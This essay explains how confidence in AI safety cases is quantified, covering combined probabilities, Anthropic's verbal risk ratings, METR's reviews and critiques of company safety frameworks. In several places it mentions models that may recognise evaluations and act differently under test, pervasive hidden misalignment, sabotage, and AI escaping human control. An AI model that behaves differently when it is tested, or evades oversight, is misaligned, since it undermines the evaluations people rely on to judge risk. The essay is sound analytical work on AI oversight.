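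The claim may also contain a probability of its own, such as a failure rate. Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it. A developer can claim with lower confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, or claim with higher confidence that damage above a certain sum has at most a certain probability. Developers in other industries can sometimes avoid this trade-off by following a standard that specifies how much safety work each level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models.

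There are two ways to combine the probabilities of the parts. If part i has a doubt of dᵢ, the "sum of doubts" method gives the whole argument a confidence of

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ),

and the "product" method gives

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₖ).

Barrett and colleagues found that a seven-part fragment of the cyber case needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, with either method. With only 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be 65% by the first method and 70% by the second. They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgements about future events. A complete safety case has many more parts, and with 50, each would need 99.9% for the same overall confidence.

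Multiplying the confidence levels assumes that the doubts are independent. Adding the doubts gives a worst case that holds however they are related, as in the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. When every part has to be true, assuming independence is often cautious, because doubts tend to have common causes. If the seven parts could only fail together, 95% confidence in each would give 95% overall.

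Assuming independence is much riskier when a developer offers several arguments for the same claim, each sufficient on its own. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such arguments might make high confidence easier to achieve. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But if both rely on tests that the model may have recognised as tests, that chance could stay close to 10%.

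Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to get probabilities for the parts. In this method, experts make separate estimates, consider the group's answers and revise their own. They used language models as the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect but does not make the estimates calibrated. If ten experts make independent errors, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by about two-thirds, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 9%. Language models trained on similar text may well make similar errors. A panel could instead state only the few beliefs it can defend, as in conservative Bayesian inference.

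Bloomfield and colleagues' calculation showed that 95% confidence is far too low for a catastrophic harm. A seven-part argument would need a doubt of about one in seven million for each part to keep the total doubt below one in a million. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms require, but they found that trying to estimate confidence can improve the safety case.

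### What "low" means in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases but state their conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

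These ratings show the direction of the change but not its size. If "very low" covered everything below one in 1,000, the risk could have risen from one in a million to nearly one in 1,000 before the wording had to change. Nobody can check whether the ratings are calibrated unless each one stands for a range of probabilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, as opposed to limited to particular contexts, is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it:

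- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced pervasive misalignment.
- The alignment assessment of these models makes it "unlikely".

Whether four moderate claims justify a strong one depends on how their errors are related. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four claims are wrong is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.6%. If a single cause could make all four wrong, the chance could be as high as 20%. One possible common cause is a model that recognises tests, since both the current assessment and past experience may rely on tests. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument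 is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

Another of the eight claims is that if unknown pervasive misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "somewhat likely" means 60% and "very unlikely" means 5%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 2%. If "very unlikely" instead means one in 1,000, the chance is 0.04%, so two readers who accept the whole argument could still differ by a factor of 50.

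All these claims express degrees of belief about something fixed but unknown, so their uncertainty is epistemic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) follows the order of a Bayesian calculation. It starts with "prior expectations", based on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and then turns to evidence from the alignment assessment. A prior based on earlier models is justified only to the extent that the new model resembles them, a weakness that Littlewood and Strigini identified in software.

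The claim that "expected harm" from known misalignment is low concerns the average severity of possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death, so a reader who cares most about catastrophes also needs to see the probabilities separately.

### What METR agreed with

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

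The best guess is a degree of belief. The doubt about the methods is closer to the frequentist idea of a procedure's error rate. Here, that rate is how often producing a risk report in this way would lead to a conclusion of "low" if the risk were actually high. Power calculations for capability tests similarly estimate how often a test would clear a safe model.

That error rate determines how much a reader should learn from the report. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that such reports always conclude "low" when the risk is low. If the reports also conclude "low" half the time when the risk is high, reading one reduces that chance to 11%. If they conclude "low" 90% of the time when the risk is high, it falls only to 18%. In that case, the reader may still think the risk is probably low, but almost entirely because they thought so before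 reading the report.

A safety claim based on limited capability also may not hold for the next model, and limited capability is hard to establish even for the current one. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and the tests could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because this judgement relied partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, "likely" expresses a belief rather than a confidence bound.

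METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about a different danger, that AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up dangerously. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February version, concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". The reviewers could reject Anthropic's argument and still believe the risk is very low.

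METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. "Plausible" here means only that the evidence does not rule the possibility out, and it does not specify a probability. The theories that Bengio and colleagues' guardrail keeps on its list are plausible in the same sense.

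| Statement | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | Degree of belief about a fixed fact |
| Anthropic: expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Average of severity, weighted by degrees of belief |
| Jurkovic and colleagues: the best guess is that risk was low | Degree of belief |
| Jurkovic and colleagues: the methods might not detect a higher risk | Error rate of a procedure |
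| METR: Mythos 5 is "likely unable" to automate long projects | Degree of belief, without an upper bound from tests |
| METR: the models "plausibly" crossed a threshold | Possibility not ruled out, without a probability |

None of these statements includes an interval with known coverage or the result of a bet. Most are about a particular model's hidden tendencies or its ability to do something new, and there is no obvious population from which to draw 10,000 independent trials.

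Outsiders often cannot check the reasoning behind such judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it.

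### When the argument itself is wrong

The earlier example of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula had an argument that put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion and a one in 1,000 chance that the argument was flawed. If a flaw would mean a risk of 1%, ten times higher than in that example, the full risk is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated figure.

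Refining the calculation does not help. If the developer improved the system until the same argument gave a risk of one in a trillion, the full risk would still be about one in 100,000. To reduce the risk from a flaw in the argument to one in a billion, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw from one in 1,000 to one in ten million, or limit the possible damage if the argument were wrong.

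A second argument can help if its flaws are independent of those in the first. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in one in a million cases, and the full risk would fall to about one in 100 million. But if one in ten of the flaws in the first argument also ruined the second, both would be flawed in about one in 10,000 cases, and the full risk would be about one in a million.

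The weakest number in this calculation is the 1%, the risk we should assume if we set the argument aside. People who disagree about AI will disagree about this figure far more than about the arithmetic. Someone who thinks the risk would be one in a billion even without the argument has no reason to adjust the estimate. If the argument gives a higher risk than we would otherwise expect, the possibility of a flaw can lower the estimate. That possibility matters most when a developer uses an argument to claim that something is far safer than it would otherwise appear.

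Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory behind an estimate, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation. The calculation in the running example is the rule of three, which is easy to check. A flaw is more likely in the model, which assumes that test queries resemble real ones and that the judge recognises every catastrophe.

Safety arguments can also fail because the developer does not know what is happening in its own company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that eleven months of contractor conversations had run without those filters. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded its own safety verdict from February. This does not prove that anyone was harmed, and one revision is too few to estimate how often such arguments fail.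 But if only one risk report in 1,000 had a serious flaw, a developer that published ten would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one.

### What the rules ask for

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from their most capable models. The estimates may be numbers, words such as "moderate", or both. Companies also agree to leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their assessments, but they do not have to state their confidence as a number.

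*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five safety frameworks written by AI companies between December 2023 and March 2025. It found that none provided for estimating probabilities, including the chance that a test would miss a dangerous capability. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but gave only the three writers' own views. OpenAI's framework used verbal ratings to limit acceptable risk. The company could deploy models rated "medium" or below after safeguards and continue developing those rated "high" or below.

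Collman and colleagues objected to the frameworks' wording as well as to the missing numbers. Google DeepMind, for example, described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, but it could only know which models it had assessed as posing them. Leaving out "we assess" presents a belief as a fact and hides the chance that the assessment is wrong. In the frameworks, developers also tended to treat the capabilities found in tests as the model's full capabilities, although a test can only show that a model is at least that capable.

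In its framework, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no danger outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Yet it left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues did not accept ignorance of a risk as a reason to leave it out, though they would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk from persuasion was below some percentage.

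Some of this criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic assesses overall risk in its newer risk reports and discusses how its own arguments could fail. But readers still cannot tell from the overall ratings of "very low" and "low" how much risk the company considers acceptable.

### Would numbers help?

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk they are creating, how reliable their safeguards are and how much risk they will accept, and to explain each number. They point to NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They expect honest estimates for AI to be alarmingly high, and think that commercial pressure discourages companies from making them.

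Collman and colleagues argue that companies should publish the numbers largely so that critics can dispute them, because people can challenge a number and its derivation more easily than an unstated belief. They think even a guess is worth publishing if the company updates it as it learns more. When little is known, a good assessment should show high uncertainty.

Their own argument about incentives suggests a second objection. A company that avoids publishing a number because of commercial pressure could, under the same pressure, publish a reassuringly low one. Decision-makers might then trust "0.01%" more than "low", although both rest on the same guess. Nobody could wait for enough catastrophes to learn whether the company's estimates were calibrated. The number would be useful mainly if independent reviewers could see how the company reached it and had the power to act when they disagreed.

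Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes here in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more concrete evidence, which she thinks matters more at present than checking the claims in a structured safety case.

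Cotra's proposal would let people with different priors see the evidence and update their own beliefs. Other companies could copy safety methods that worked, and scientists outside the industry could judge whether an evaluator had done its job well. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how hard this is when the most informative evidence is also commercially valuable.

Anyone comparing a risk with a limit needs a number, even if the evidence is published. Suppose two reviewers both rate a model's risk as "low", but one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 100,000. If a regulator tolerates 1 in 10,000, the first reviewer's estimate should block the release and the second's should allow it. A regulator who saw only the word "low" would think they agreed. The reviewers could also give ranges. If both said that the risk was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the regulator would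 know that the evidence did not yet show whether the model met the limit.
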